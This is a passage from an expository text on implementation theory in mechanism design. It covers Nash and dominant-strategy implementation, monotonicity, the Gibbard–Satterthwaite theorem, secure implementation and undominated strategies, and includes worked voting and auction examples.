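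When fewer rankings are possible, removing the awkward outcomes can make others awkward. Moore and Repullo's 1990 condition, which is exact in any environment, deals with this by requiring that suitable attainable sets exist. *On the necessary and sufficient conditions for Nash implementation* (Sjöström, 1991) shows how to construct them. Once the problematic outcomes are gone, the designer removes the awkward ones, then any that have become awkward, until none are left. *Nash implementation theory* (Korpela, 2010) combines the two approaches into a single condition that generalises monotonicity.

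Danilov (1992) calls an outcome c in agent i's lower contour set at (a, θ) *essential* if F picks c in some state where every outcome i likes no better than c belongs to that set. F is *essentially monotonic* if monotonicity holds when each agent's lower contour set at (a, θ) is replaced by its essential outcomes. In Maskin's example, the rule picks c only when voter 1 ranks it first, so c is not essential for her when she prefers b to a. When there are at least three agents and all strict rankings are possible, essential monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for Nash implementation. Yamato proved that it is sufficient in any environment with three or more agents, though it is not always necessary.

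Under the same assumptions, awkward outcomes never arise for *neutral* rules, which treat all outcomes alike. Suppose a neutral, monotonic rule chooses a in state θ, and this makes c look awkward in state θ′. Swap a and c in everyone's ranking in θ′. Then a has not fallen for anyone compared with θ, so monotonicity requires the rule to pick a in the swapped state. Neutrality then requires it to pick c in θ′. This proves Moulin's 1983 theorem that a neutral rule is Nash implementable if and only if it is monotonic. Most voting rules are neutral, so the theorem applies to them.

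Other approaches avoid removing outcomes. Benoît and Ok (2006) kept Maskin's mechanism and weakened no veto power to a condition they call limited veto power. Their *Nash implementation without no-veto power* (2008) proves that with at least three agents, monotonicity alone is enough if the mechanism may use lotteries or awards, which occur only out of equilibrium. The result for awards resembles the case of money, since n − 1 agents are hard to satisfy at once when each could win something more.

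### Which familiar rules pass

The weak Pareto rule meets the sufficient conditions for Nash implementation in every environment with three or more agents. It is monotonic because if no outcome is strictly better than a for everyone, that remains true when preferences change without lowering a in anyone's ranking. It also satisfies no veto power.

Plurality rule, which picks the outcome with the most first places, fails. In this example, seven voters rank three candidates from best to worst:

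| Voters | Ranking in θ | Ranking in θ′ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, b, a | b, c, a |

In θ, a wins with three first places. In θ′, two voters have moved b ahead of c, and b wins with four. Nobody has changed how she ranks a against any other outcome, since those two voters rank a last in both states, so a monotonic rule would still have to pick a. The plurality rule picks a single winner in each state, so it contains no smaller rule that might be monotonic, and weak implementation fails too. The Borda rule has the same problem in Vartiainen's example with five outcomes, and so does the Copeland rule, which compares candidates by their pairwise majority contests.

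A monotonic rule also cannot be fully Pareto optimal if agents may have any pattern of indifference between outcomes. Suppose F picks a in a state where the agents do not all share a top outcome. Then some agent strictly prefers another outcome b to a. Suppose everyone else becomes indifferent between a and b, and nothing else changes. No outcome has moved above a in anyone's ranking, so a monotonic rule still picks a, although b is now better for one agent and no worse for the others. Hurwicz and Schmeidler published this result in 1978.

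With strict preferences the conflict disappears, and if every strict ranking is possible, a monotonic rule that satisfies strong unanimity must be Pareto optimal. Suppose everyone prefers a to b but F picks b. Everyone ranks a above b, so moving a to the top of every ranking does not lower b relative to any alternative, and by monotonicity F still picks b. But a is now everyone's strict favourite, so by strong unanimity F picks only a, a contradiction.

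Amartya Sen showed that no Pareto optimal rule can give each of two people the final say over even one pair of outcomes. Peleg pointed out in 1998 that no monotonic and strongly unanimous rule can therefore do so either. With three or more outcomes, single-valued monotonic rules are dictatorial.

### Integer games and mixed strategies

Many economists dislike the integer game. When the players' favourites differ, it has no equilibrium in which each player names a definite number, because a loser can always name a higher one. Maskin's mechanism thus eliminates bad equilibria by putting the agents in a game with no such equilibrium, and nobody can say what real people would do there. Matthew Jackson made the best-known version of this criticism in 1992.

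Some proofs use a *modulo game* instead. Each agent names a number from 1 to n, and the remainder when the sum is divided by n determines who gets her chosen outcome. This keeps the number of messages finite if the outcomes and states are finite. But by Nash's theorem, every finite game has an equilibrium if players can use *mixed strategies*, choosing their messages at random, and in a modulo game that equilibrium may well have bad outcomes.

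The original proof ignores mixed strategies, and Maskin and Sjostrom show that this matters even for the rules on consensus and dissent. An agent who does not know what the others will send may be afraid to name her favourite outcome. Naming it would win her the integer game against some of their messages, but against a consensus on another outcome it might break the rule for dissenters and leave her with that outcome, which she may dislike. Maskin's 1999 paper solves this by letting each agent attach a list to her message, stating what she would want against each possible consensus. She then loses nothing by also naming her favourite outcome and a large number. This removes the bad mixed equilibria, but the mechanism still uses an integer game.

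Serrano replies that integer games are only a method of proof, and that more realistic mechanisms exist for particular applications. This is a good answer to the objection that real institutions would not use integer games, but an example of Jackson's shows that designers cannot always implement the same rules without them.

There are two agents and four outcomes. Agent 1 always ranks a first and b second, and likes c and d least, equally. Agent 2 ranks a, b, d, c in θ. In θ′ she ranks b first and a second, and likes c and d least, equally. The rule picks a in θ and c in θ′, and it is monotonic. Suppose a finite mechanism implements it when players do not randomise. If we repeatedly discard every message that can lead only to c or d, some messages survive, because a pair of them produces a in θ. The smaller game has a mixed equilibrium in θ′, which must sometimes produce a or b, since agent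 2 could otherwise do better. It remains an equilibrium when the discarded messages are restored, because against the surviving messages they lead only to c or d, which both agents like least in θ′. The original mechanism therefore has a mixed equilibrium that can produce a or b when the rule picks c. However, few designers would want a rule that picks one of the worst outcomes for everyone.

### Letting mixed equilibria count

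Mezzetti and Renou (2010), in *Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, argue that if mixed equilibria count against a mechanism when they produce unwanted outcomes, they should also count in its favour when they produce wanted ones. A mixed strategy can represent the other players' uncertainty about what a player will do, even if that player does not randomise. Experiments also suggest that mixed equilibria predict behaviour well in some games. Mezzetti and Renou therefore require the outcomes that can occur in some equilibrium, pure or mixed, to be exactly those that F picks. This must hold however strongly the players feel about the outcomes, as long as their rankings stay the same.

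In their example, player 1 ranks b, a, c, d in θ and a, d, c, b in θ′. Player 2 ranks c, a, b, d in θ and c, d, a, b in θ′. The rule picks only a in θ and all four outcomes in θ′. It is not monotonic, because b is last for both players in θ′ and rises for both of them in θ, where the rule drops it. Each player has two messages:

| | Player 2 sends m₁ | Player 2 sends m₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 sends m₁ | a | b |
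| Player 1 sends m₂ | d | c |

In θ, m₁ is always better for player 1, and player 2's best reply is also m₁, so the only equilibrium gives a. In θ′, each player wants to match the other's message, so both sending m₁ is an equilibrium, as is both sending m₂. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which all four outcomes have positive probability. The mechanism therefore implements the rule in the new sense, although b and d occur only when the players' messages differ.

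Mezzetti and Renou replace monotonicity with a weaker necessary condition, which restricts the rule only when *all* the outcomes it picks in θ keep their standing. Several rules that are not monotonic satisfy it, including the full Pareto rule when indifference is possible. But almost all of these rules pick several outcomes. For a social choice function with strict preferences, such as Solomon's, the condition is equivalent to Maskin's.

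### Finite mechanisms with lotteries and payments

Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022) prove in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* that a designer who can use lotteries and money can implement a social choice function with a finite mechanism, even when mixed equilibria are counted, if and only if the function is monotonic. The mechanism has no integer or modulo game, and the result holds with as few as two agents. Chen and colleagues assume that money enters everyone's payoff additively.

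Each agent reports her own preferences and, separately, everybody's preferences. The designer draws two agents at random and compares what one says about everybody with what the other says about herself. If the reports reveal a preference reversal, the outcome is usually a *test allocation*, which the second agent would want only if the first had lied about her. With a small probability, the outcome is instead a lottery that depends on what the two agents said about themselves and makes honesty strictly better for each of them. The designer uses fines to punish disagreement about anyone's preferences.

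An agent can therefore lie about herself without loss only if her report never affects the outcome, which requires that everyone agree and nobody challenge. In any other case, all the agents are honest about themselves, and the fines then make them honest about each other, which leaves nothing to challenge. Either way, all the agents report the same state, nobody challenges it, and by monotonicity its outcome is the one the function selects in the true state. Nobody pays anything in equilibrium. With three or more agents, the result extends to rules that pick several outcomes. If the function is monotonic even without payments, the threatened fines can be arbitrarily small.

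Allowing payments also enlarges the set of outcomes, and a rule that fails monotonicity on a small set may satisfy it on a larger one. Suppose the real mother would pay up to 100 to have the baby rather than let her rival have him, and an impostor only up to 10. Beth then prefers "Beth gets the baby and pays 50" to letting Ann have him if Beth is the mother, but not if Ann is. This preference reversal was missing from Solomon's original problem, so the theorem now covers his rule. However, *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes* (2022) objects that the usual assumption about money, which rules out wealth effects, makes such models less credible as solutions to the original dispute. A poor mother might be unable to outbid a rich impostor.

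Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, extend the result to a broader solution concept. In a *correlated equilibrium*, the players' messages may depend on each other, as if a mediator drew a combination of messages at random and privately told each player hers, and nobody gains by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the designer must rule out bad outcomes in more equilibria, and monotonicity is still necessary. Banerjee and colleagues prove that it is also sufficient, again with a finite mechanism, lotteries and payments.

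The broader concept is attractive because players can reach a correlated equilibrium without much reasoning. In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that play in a repeated game approaches the set of correlated equilibria if players switch more often to the actions they most regret not having taken. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a buyer and a seller who learned this way without knowing each other's preferences, and the pair converged on the outcomes the designer wanted. This partly answers the complaint that implementation theory assumes too much of its agents. However, the evidence so far comes from simulated traders, and learning by regret takes many rounds, so it would not work for a case that is decided only once, like Solomon's.

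## Dominant strategies, unanimity and dictatorship

Nash equilibrium is a sensible prediction only when agents can anticipate each other's behaviour, and the theorems so far also assume that they know each other's preferences. A designer could drop both assumptions if every agent had a *dominant strategy*, one that is best for her whatever the others do. But when agents may rank three or more outcomes in any order, the only unanimous social choice functions that can be implemented in dominant strategies are dictatorships.

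### Strategy-proofness

The revelation principle holds for dominant strategies, so the designer need only consider direct mechanisms, in which each agent reports her preferences. A social choice function f is *strategy-proof* if reporting honestly is always a dominant strategy in the direct mechanism that applies f to the reports.

The Borda rule is not strategy-proof. In the earlier example with four outcomes, agent 1 ranks them a, c, d, b, while agents 2 and 3 rank them b, a, c, d. The rule picks a, with 10 points to 9 for b. If agent 2 instead reports b, c, d, a, then a falls to 8 points and her favourite, b, wins with 9. Maskin and Sjostrom recall that Borda knew about this weakness and intended his method only for "honest men".

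A designer might hope to ask for less, namely that honesty be a Nash equilibrium of the direct mechanism in every state. If any combination of individual preferences is possible, this turns out to be the same requirement, as Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin proved in 1979. Whatever the others report, there is a state in which their reports are true and agent i's preferences are what they actually are. Honesty is a best reply for her in that state, so it is a best reply to those reports in every state where she has the same preferences. (The scheme in which everyone reports the whole state escapes this argument, because there the others' reports also describe agent i.)

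### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published the central result separately, in 1973 and 1975. Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2026), in *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship*, state it in terms of unanimity. Suppose there are at least two agents and a finite set of at least three outcomes, and each agent may rank the outcomes in any strict order. Then every unanimous and strategy-proof social choice function is dictatorial, meaning that it chooses the same agent's favourite outcome in every state.

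The theorem fails without unanimity. The designer could ignore outcome c and hold a majority vote between a and b, which gives everyone a dominant strategy and has no dictator. This rule violates unanimity because it chooses a or b even when everyone ranks c first.

Another version of the theorem replaces unanimity with the assumption that f picks at least three different outcomes across all the states. The dictator then gets her favourite among the outcomes f picks. The two versions are close because a strategy-proof function is always unanimous over the outcomes it ever picks. Suppose f picks a in some state, and let the agents switch, one at a time, to rankings with a at the top. The outcome stays a throughout, since otherwise the agent who has just switched would do better to report her old ranking.

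The proof is short for two agents and three outcomes. Write abc for the ranking with a first, b second and c last, and let f be unanimous and strategy-proof.

1. Suppose agent 1 reports abc and agent 2 reports bac. If the outcome were c, agent 1 could put b on top, which would give b by *unanimity*, and she prefers b to c. *Strategy-proofness* rules out such a gain, so the outcome is a or b. Suppose it is a.
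2. Let agent 2 report bca instead. The outcome is still not c, for the same reason as before. It is not b either, by *strategy-proofness*, because an agent 2 whose true ranking is bac would then get b by claiming bca. So the outcome is still a.
3. An agent 2 whose true ranking is bca now gets her worst outcome. By *strategy-proofness*, no other report can get her anything better. So when agent 1 reports abc, the outcome is a whatever agent 2 reports.
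4. An agent 1 whose true ranking is acb can get a by claiming abc, so by *strategy-proofness* she must also get it by telling the truth. Agent 1 therefore gets a whenever she ranks it first.

If the outcome in step 1 had been b, the same argument with the roles reversed would show that agent 2 gets b whenever she ranks it first. The argument also works for any other pair of outcomes. Suppose agent 1 reports cba and agent 2 reports bca. Then either agent 1 gets c whenever she ranks it first, or agent 2 gets b whenever she ranks it first. The latter is impossible, because agent 1 gets a whenever she ranks it first, even if agent 2 ranks b first. So agent 1 also gets c whenever she ranks it first. The same argument with agent 1 reporting bca and agent 2 reporting cba shows that agent 1 gets b whenever she ranks it first, so she is a dictator.

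### Why Nash implementation runs into the same theorem

Nash implementation requires only monotonicity, but when every strict ranking is possible, a monotonic social choice function is also strategy-proof.

Suppose that a monotonic function f picks a in state θ, and that one agent can get b, which she prefers to a, by misreporting her ranking. Her false report and the others' true ones describe another state, θ′, in which f picks b. Let θ″ be a state in which everyone ranks a and b above all other outcomes and keeps the order of those two from θ. No outcome moves above a in anyone's ranking from θ to θ″, so by monotonicity f picks a in θ″. No outcome moves above b from θ′ to θ″, because the agent who lied ranks b first in θ″ and everyone else orders a and b as in θ′. So f picks b in θ″ too. Since f picks only one outcome in each state, this is a contradiction, and no agent can gain by lying.

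Together with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this proves Muller and Satterthwaite's 1977 result. If every strict ranking is possible, a Nash-implementable social choice function that picks at least three different outcomes across the states is dictatorial.

Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin showed that the first half of the argument needs only a *rich domain*, a set of possible preferences that contains a suitable θ″ wherever the argument uses one. On a rich domain where every combination of agents' preferences is possible, a monotonic function is strategy-proof even against groups, meaning that no group can make all its members strictly better off by misreporting together. The usual preferences in models of trade form a rich domain. Zhou proved in 1991 that, with two traders, every Pareto optimal and strategy-proof function on this domain is dictatorial.

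Conversely, every strategy-proof function is monotonic if preferences are strict and any combination of the agents' possible preferences can occur. Monotonicity and strategy-proofness are therefore equivalent for social choice functions defined on all strict rankings. So a designer who wants a single outcome in each state gains nothing from the agents' knowledge of each other's preferences.

The proof does not extend to rules that pick several outcomes, because it reaches a contradiction only if f cannot pick both a and b in θ″. The weak Pareto rule does pick both, and it is Nash implementable with three or more agents. But the designer no longer controls which of the two the group gets, because that depends on which equilibrium the agents play.

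### Two outcomes, or outcomes on a line

With only two outcomes, the last part of the proof fails. A rule can choose a whenever agent 1 prefers it and also whenever agent 2 prefers it, so that a wins unless both prefer b. With an odd number of voters and no indifference, majority rule is strategy-proof, even against manipulation by groups.

With more than two outcomes, the designer can avoid dictatorship if she knows enough about the form of people's rankings. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the outcomes lie on a line and each agent likes an outcome less the further it is from her favourite on either side. Suppose five people with such preferences share an office, and their ideal temperatures are 17, 18, 20, 22 and 23 degrees. The *median rule* sets the thermostat at the middle report, 20. The person who wants 22 changes nothing by asking for 30, and if she asks for 16, the median falls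 to 18, which is worse for her. Similar reasoning applies to everyone, whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The rule is also unanimous and treats everyone alike.

Hervé Moulin studied a wider class of such rules in 1980. At one extreme is the rule that picks the lowest reported favourite. Truth-telling is a dominant strategy under this rule when preferences are single-peaked, but may not be otherwise. Suppose a town can build a cheap, a medium or an expensive road, and it builds the cheapest one that anyone reports as her favourite. One voter ranks the expensive road first, the cheap one second and the medium one last. If everyone else reports the medium road, the town builds it when she tells the truth, so she does better by claiming to want the cheap one.

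Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, prove that this dependence is exact both on a line and on a *tree*, a network with a single path between any two outcomes. For each end point of the tree, they define a rule that picks the outcome nearest to that end point from among the reported favourites and the outcomes on the paths between them. These rules are unanimous and treat all agents alike. If every outcome could be someone's favourite, the rules are all strategy-proof exactly when preferences are single-peaked on the tree.

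Some restrictions on preferences still leave only dictatorial rules. Suppose four options are arranged in a circle, and each voter ranks them by starting at her favourite and going round in one direction or the other. Only eight of the 24 strict rankings are then possible, yet every unanimous and strategy-proof social choice function is still dictatorial.

Nobody has found the exact condition under which this happens, but Panda and colleagues prove that one fairly simple condition is sufficient. It has two parts. First, any possible ranking can be turned into any other by repeatedly swapping neighbouring outcomes, with every ranking along the way also possible. Second, starting from any possible ranking with x on top and making such swaps while x stays there, at least two different outcomes can be brought into a position where the next swap puts them first. Single-peaked preferences fail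 the second part. A voter whose favourite is at the end of the line must rank its only neighbour second, so no other outcome can replace the favourite in one swap. If voters may also have *single-dipped* preferences, with a worst point on the line instead of a best one, the condition holds and dictatorship returns.

The same paper considers agents who can misreport only by swapping two neighbouring outcomes, perhaps because a bigger lie would not be credible. In the circular example, no two possible rankings differ by a single such swap, so these agents cannot lie, and many unanimous functions without a dictator become available. For these agents, the condition on swaps is necessary for unanimity to force dictatorship, but whether it is always sufficient is still open.

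### Money

In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins the object and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, because a bidder's bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does. William Vickrey analysed this auction in 1961. Theodore Groves and Edward Clarke later extended the idea to other group decisions, assuming that each agent's payoff is the value she places on the decision plus the money she receives.

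In a Groves mechanism, the group takes the decision with the highest total reported value, and each agent receives the sum of the others' reported values, less an amount that does not depend on her own report. Apart from that amount, her payoff equals her own value for the decision plus the others' reported values. The group maximises this sum if she reports truthfully, so she has no reason to lie.

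The difficulty is balancing the budget. Suppose two neighbours could settle a boundary dispute, and the settlement is worth 10 to one and −4 to the other, for a total gain of 6. If each receives the other's reported value, the first pays 4 and the second receives 10, leaving each with 6. Their gains add up to 12, but the settlement created only 6, so an outsider has to supply the rest. By a 1977 theorem of Green and Laffont, no dominant-strategy mechanism can always take the best decision, leave nobody worse off than under the status quo, and do without outside money.

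Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, asks how much the designer must know to get round this. In the example, she could charge each neighbour a fee of 4 for settling, and let them settle only if their reported values add up to at least 4. Honest reporting is still a dominant strategy, each neighbour ends up with 2, and 2 is left over. But if the total gain were 3, a worthwhile settlement would fall through, and if it were 9, each neighbour would get 5 and the outsider would have to pay again. The fee works only if the total gain is zero or between 4 and 8.

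Nakamura proves that, for n agents, it is enough for the designer to know that any positive gain lies between (n − 1)r/n and r for some number r, and that a wider range would not be enough. With two agents, she can be wrong by a factor of two, but with ten she must know the gain to within about 10%. For the payments to balance exactly, she must know the gain exactly. Money therefore works much better for small groups, and even then the designer needs a good estimate of the gain.

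### Lotteries

The designer could also use a lottery to choose the outcome. In 1977, Gibbard called a lottery rule strategy-proof if no lie ever raises an agent's expected utility, for any utility function consistent with her ranking. If every strict ranking of three or more outcomes is possible, and an outcome that everyone ranks first must be chosen with certainty, the only strategy-proof rules are *random dictatorships*, which give each agent a fixed chance of being the dictator, whatever anyone reports.

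A random dictatorship with equal chances draws one agent's ballot at random and picks the outcome ranked first on it. This is fair before the draw but can rule out a compromise. If one of two agents ranks the outcomes a, c, b and the other b, c, a, the rule never picks c, even if both think it almost as good as their favourite.

Unanimity is essential here as well. Without it, the designer could draw two outcomes at random and hold a majority vote between them, which is strategy-proof and gives nobody special power. This procedure violates unanimity because the draw may leave out an outcome that everyone ranks first.

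### When honesty is obviously best

A dominant strategy may not look dominant. A bidder who values an object at 10 in a second-price auction might reason that she could lose with a bid of 10 but win at a price of 1 with a bid of 8. To see that 10 is the better bid, she has to compare the two against the same rival bid.

Li (2017) proposed a stricter requirement that spares agents this reasoning. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, compared with any alternative, its worst possible result from the point where the two first differ is at least as good as the alternative's best. Suppose an auctioneer raises the price until only one bidder remains, and a bidder who values the item at 10 plans to quit at that price. While the price is below 10, quitting gives her zero and following her plan cannot give her less, so staying in is obviously better. In laboratory experiments, people follow their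 dominant strategy far more often in this auction than in the sealed-bid version.

Panda and Pramanik (2026) report in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* that the top trading cycles procedure for swapping houses is not obviously strategy-proof, and that in the standard matching model the deferred acceptance algorithm is not obviously strategy-proof for the proposing side. Median rules can be obviously strategy-proof only if they meet an extra condition.

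Panda and Pramanik study groups that must adopt a plan before some uncertainty is resolved. Ann could decide what happens if it rains, for example, and Bob what happens if it stays dry. This arrangement is unanimous and strategy-proof. But if Ann chooses first and names her favourite outcome for rain, Bob may pick her least favourite for dry weather. If she names her second favourite, he may pick her favourite. When she likes her top two outcomes for rain almost equally, the best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty, so honesty is not obviously dominant. They prove that in this setting the only unanimous functions with an obviously strategy-proof mechanism are dictatorships.

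### A second-price auction with a bad equilibrium

Even when honesty is a dominant strategy, the mechanism may have other Nash equilibria with bad outcomes. Suppose that in a second-price auction, bidder 1 values the object at 10 and bidder 2 values it at 5. The designer wants bidder 1 to win and pay 5.

| Bidder 1 bids | Bidder 2 bids | Result | Payoffs of 1 and 2 | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
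| 10 | 5 | 1 wins and pays 5 | 5 and 0 | Yes |
| 10 | 3 | 1 wins and pays 3 | 7 and 0 | Yes |
| 6 | 8 | 2 wins and pays 6 | 0 and −1 | No, bidder 2 would rather lose |
| 0 | 20 | 2 wins and pays 0 | 0 and 5 | Yes |

In the last row, bidder 1 could win only by bidding more than 20 and paying 20 for something worth 10 to her. Bidder 2 gets the object for nothing. Neither gains by changing her bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which the object goes to the bidder who values it less. The same is true whenever bidder 1 bids at most 5 and bidder 2 bids at least 10.

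Bidder 2's bid of 20 is weakly dominated, like the votes for y in the three-voter example. Bidding truthfully is each bidder's only dominant strategy, so the auction fully implements the designer's goal in dominant strategies, though not in Nash equilibrium. Some strategy-proof functions are not fully implemented even in dominant strategies, because an agent has several dominant strategies and one of them leads to the wrong outcome. This cannot happen if every lie that can change the outcome also changes the liar's own payoff in some circumstances.

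### Secure implementation

*Secure implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007) proposes requiring implementation in dominant strategies and in Nash equilibrium at once. A mechanism *securely implements* f if, in every state, some dominant-strategy equilibrium gives the outcome f assigns to that state, and every Nash equilibrium gives it too.

They prove that a function f is securely implementable if and only if it is strategy-proof and satisfies the *rectangular property*. Let u be the agents' true preferences and ũ a list of possible reports. The property requires f(ũ) = f(u) if each agent, when the others report as in ũ, is indifferent between reporting her part of ũ and telling the truth.

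Honesty is always a best reply in the direct mechanism of a strategy-proof function, so a lie can be a best reply only if it does exactly as well. The reports ũ are therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when each agent would do equally well by reporting honestly, given the others' reports. The rectangular property ensures that all such equilibria have the right outcome. The auction violates this property. When the bids are 0 and 20, bidder 1 gets nothing whether she bids 0 or her true value of 10, and bidder 2 gets a payoff of 5 whether she bids 20 or her true value of 5, but honest bids from both would produce a different outcome.

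The rectangular property also implies *non-bossiness*, meaning that nobody can change the outcome without changing her own payoff. A second-price auction violates this condition because a losing bidder can reduce the price the winner pays by lowering her bid, while her own payoff stays the same.

Unlike Nash implementation, secure implementation has a revelation principle, because if any mechanism securely implements f, the direct mechanism does too. Mizukami and Wakayama (2006), in *Full-Truthful Implementation in Nash Equilibria*, obtain the same class of functions by requiring only that honesty be a Nash equilibrium of the direct mechanism and that all its Nash equilibria give the outcome f prescribes.

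One of their examples shows that requiring honesty can leave an unwanted equilibrium. Two agents each have the ranking abc or cab, and the designer wants c if both have cab, and a otherwise. In the direct mechanism, when both have cab, it is an equilibrium for both to claim abc. The outcome is then a, and neither agent can change it alone. A different mechanism removes this equilibrium by choosing c if both claim abc, b if both claim cab, and a if their claims differ. When both agents have cab, the only equilibrium is for both to lie, which gives c. In the other states the equilibrium outcome is a, as the designer wants, and at least one agent lies in each.

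The scope for secure implementation depends on the setting. Saijo and colleagues find securely implementable rules that maximise total value and have no dictator when agents can pay each other and the decision is a matter of degree, such as how much of a public good to provide. For all-or-nothing projects, no securely implementable rule maximises total value. When preferences are single-peaked and there are no payments, every securely implementable rule is either dictatorial or Pareto inefficient. The median rule is not secure because if all five people in the office ask for 30 degrees, none of them can change the temperature alone, even if they would all prefer it cooler.

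Payments can help, as in a Groves mechanism. Suppose two people choose a temperature, and each suffers a loss equal to the square of its distance from her ideal. The mechanism sets the temperature at the average of their reports and charges each person the other's reported loss. Each person then wants to minimise the sum of her own true loss and the other's reported loss. That sum is smallest only at the midpoint between her true ideal and the other's report, and only an honest report produces that temperature. Any other report leaves her worse off, whatever the other person reports, so honesty is the only Nash equilibrium.

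### Experiments with secure mechanisms

Cason, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato compared the two kinds of mechanism in the laboratory in *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006). One was a Groves mechanism of the kind just described, with a single Nash equilibrium. The other was also strategy-proof but had many Nash equilibria. Subjects played in pairs and saw payoff tables instead of an explanation of the rules, so misunderstanding the rules could not account for any difference.

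Subjects played their dominant strategies clearly more often in the secure mechanism. According to Bochet and Tumennasan (2023), the rate barely reached 50% in the other mechanism, and subjects got stuck at bad equilibria. These results fit earlier experiments on the *pivotal mechanism*, in which a group decides whether to carry out a project and anyone whose report changes the decision pays for the loss it causes the others. Attiyeh and colleagues found in 2000 that very few subjects reported their true values. *The pivotal mechanism revisited* reports that nearly half of subjects played the dominant strategy when Kawagoe and Mori (2001) gave them detailed payoff tables.

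Kawagoe and Mori suspected that people miss the dominant strategy because many lies don't reduce their payoff, which makes it hard to see why the truth is best. That could also explain the result of Cason and colleagues, since a lie always reduces the liar's payoff in their secure mechanism but often doesn't in the other. Their experiment cannot separate this explanation from one based on the number of equilibria. The two are hard to separate in any strategy-proof direct mechanism, because a bad equilibrium can exist only where some lie leaves the liar's payoff unchanged.

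## Ruling out dominated strategies once

In the bad equilibrium of the second-price auction, a bidder who values the object at 5 bids 20. Bidding 20 instead of 5 can lose her money and can never gain her any. A designer might reasonably assume that people avoid such strategies. One strategy *weakly dominates* another for an agent if it never gives her a worse outcome, whatever the others do, and sometimes gives her a better one. A strategy is *undominated* if no other strategy weakly dominates it.

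Assuming that nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy also removes the bad equilibrium among the three voters who all prefer x to y. Voting x weakly dominates voting y for each of them, so all three vote x. A simple count of ballots then fully implements majority rule, and the ballot does not need Kirneva and Nuñez's second question.

Each voter has a dominant strategy here, so nobody has to predict what the others will do. In most mechanisms, players have several undominated strategies, and the result depends on whether the designer also assumes that they play an equilibrium.

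### Equilibria without dominated strategies

An *undominated Nash equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy. The change from ordinary Nash equilibrium looks small, but it makes monotonicity unnecessary. Chung and Ely (2003), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, show this with an example from Jackson and Srivastava. Agent 1 ranks the outcomes c, a, b in both states. Agent 2 ranks them a, b, c in θ and a, c, b in θ′. The designer wants a in θ and c in θ′. No outcome moves above a in anyone's ranking, so a monotonic function would have to pick a in both states, and no mechanism implements the designer's goal in Nash equilibrium. In undominated Nash equilibrium, two messages each are enough:

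| | Agent 2 sends L | Agent 2 sends R |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 sends T | a | a |
| Agent 1 sends B | b | c |

In θ, the only Nash equilibrium is T and L, which gives a. In θ′ this is still an equilibrium, just as in Maskin's proof that monotonicity is necessary. But agent 2 now prefers c to b, so L is dominated, since R is as good against T and better against B. The only undominated equilibrium in θ′ is B and R, which gives c.

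Maskin's proof uses only the outcomes an agent can reach while everyone else's messages stay fixed. Whether a strategy is dominated depends on the outcomes it gives against every message the others could send. A designer can therefore use a change in how someone ranks b against c, even if neither outcome could arise from a unilateral deviation at a.

*Nash Implementation Using Undominated Strategies* (Palfrey and Srivastava, 1991) proves that, with three or more agents, a designer can implement any rule that satisfies no veto power, provided no agent is ever indifferent between all the outcomes. For example, the theorem covers the plurality rule, which satisfies no veto power but is not monotonic.

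Palfrey's (1995) survey, also called *Implementation Theory*, outlines the proof. Suppose a mechanism like Maskin's has, in some state, an equilibrium with an unwanted outcome, in which agent i sends the message m. The designer adds a new message for each agent, with m′ as agent i's. The messages m and m′ have the same results unless all the others send their new messages. In that case m gives y and m′ gives x, an outcome that agent i prefers to y, so m is now dominated. Agent i must prefer some outcome to another for this to work, which is why nobody may be indifferent between all the outcomes.

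But m′ can replace m in the bad equilibrium, so the designer adds another message that dominates m′, then one that dominates that, and so on without end. Every message in the chain is dominated by the next, so none can be part of an undominated equilibrium. Most of the work in the proof is checking that the added messages leave the good equilibria alone. Palfrey calls the technique *tail-chasing* and doubts that many people would accept such a mechanism as a satisfactory solution. He also gives a rule for two agents and four outcomes that cannot be implemented without an infinite chain.

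### Undominated strategies without equilibrium

A designer could also drop the assumption of equilibrium and assume only that nobody plays a dominated strategy. A mechanism implements F *in undominated strategies* if, in every state θ, the outcomes that can result when everyone plays an undominated strategy are exactly those in F(θ). An agent needs to know only her own preferences to find her undominated strategies. Sen (2021) points out in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies via Bounded Mechanisms* that this approach needs no more information than dominant strategies do, so it also suits agents who know nothing about each other.

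A designer who assumes only that people avoid dominated strategies can predict little about their behaviour, yet can still implement any rule under a basic condition on preferences, as Jackson (1992) proved in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*.

One of his examples has two agents and two outcomes. Agent 2 always prefers a to b. Agent 1 prefers a in state θ and b in state θ′. The rule picks b in θ, although both agents prefer a, and picks a in θ′. Agent 1 always gets the outcome she likes less, so her dominant strategy in a direct mechanism would be to lie.

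The mechanism that implements this rule, which Sen calls "crazy", has infinitely many messages. Agent 1 can send P, Q, or any of P₁, P₂, P₃, … and Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, …. Agent 2 can send S, or any of T₁, T₂, T₃, … and V₁, V₂, V₃, ….

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 sends S | Agent 2 sends Tⱼ | Agent 2 sends Vⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | b | a | a |
| Pₖ | b | a if j ≥ k, otherwise b | b |
| Q | a | b | b |
| Qₖ | a | a | a if j ≤ k, otherwise b |

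In θ, agent 1 prefers a. For her, Q₂ dominates Q₁, because it also gives a against V₂ and is otherwise the same. Likewise, each Qₖ₊₁ dominates Qₖ. Every Qₖ dominates Q, and P dominates every Pₖ. P is undominated, since no other message gives a against every T and every V. So P is the only undominated message.

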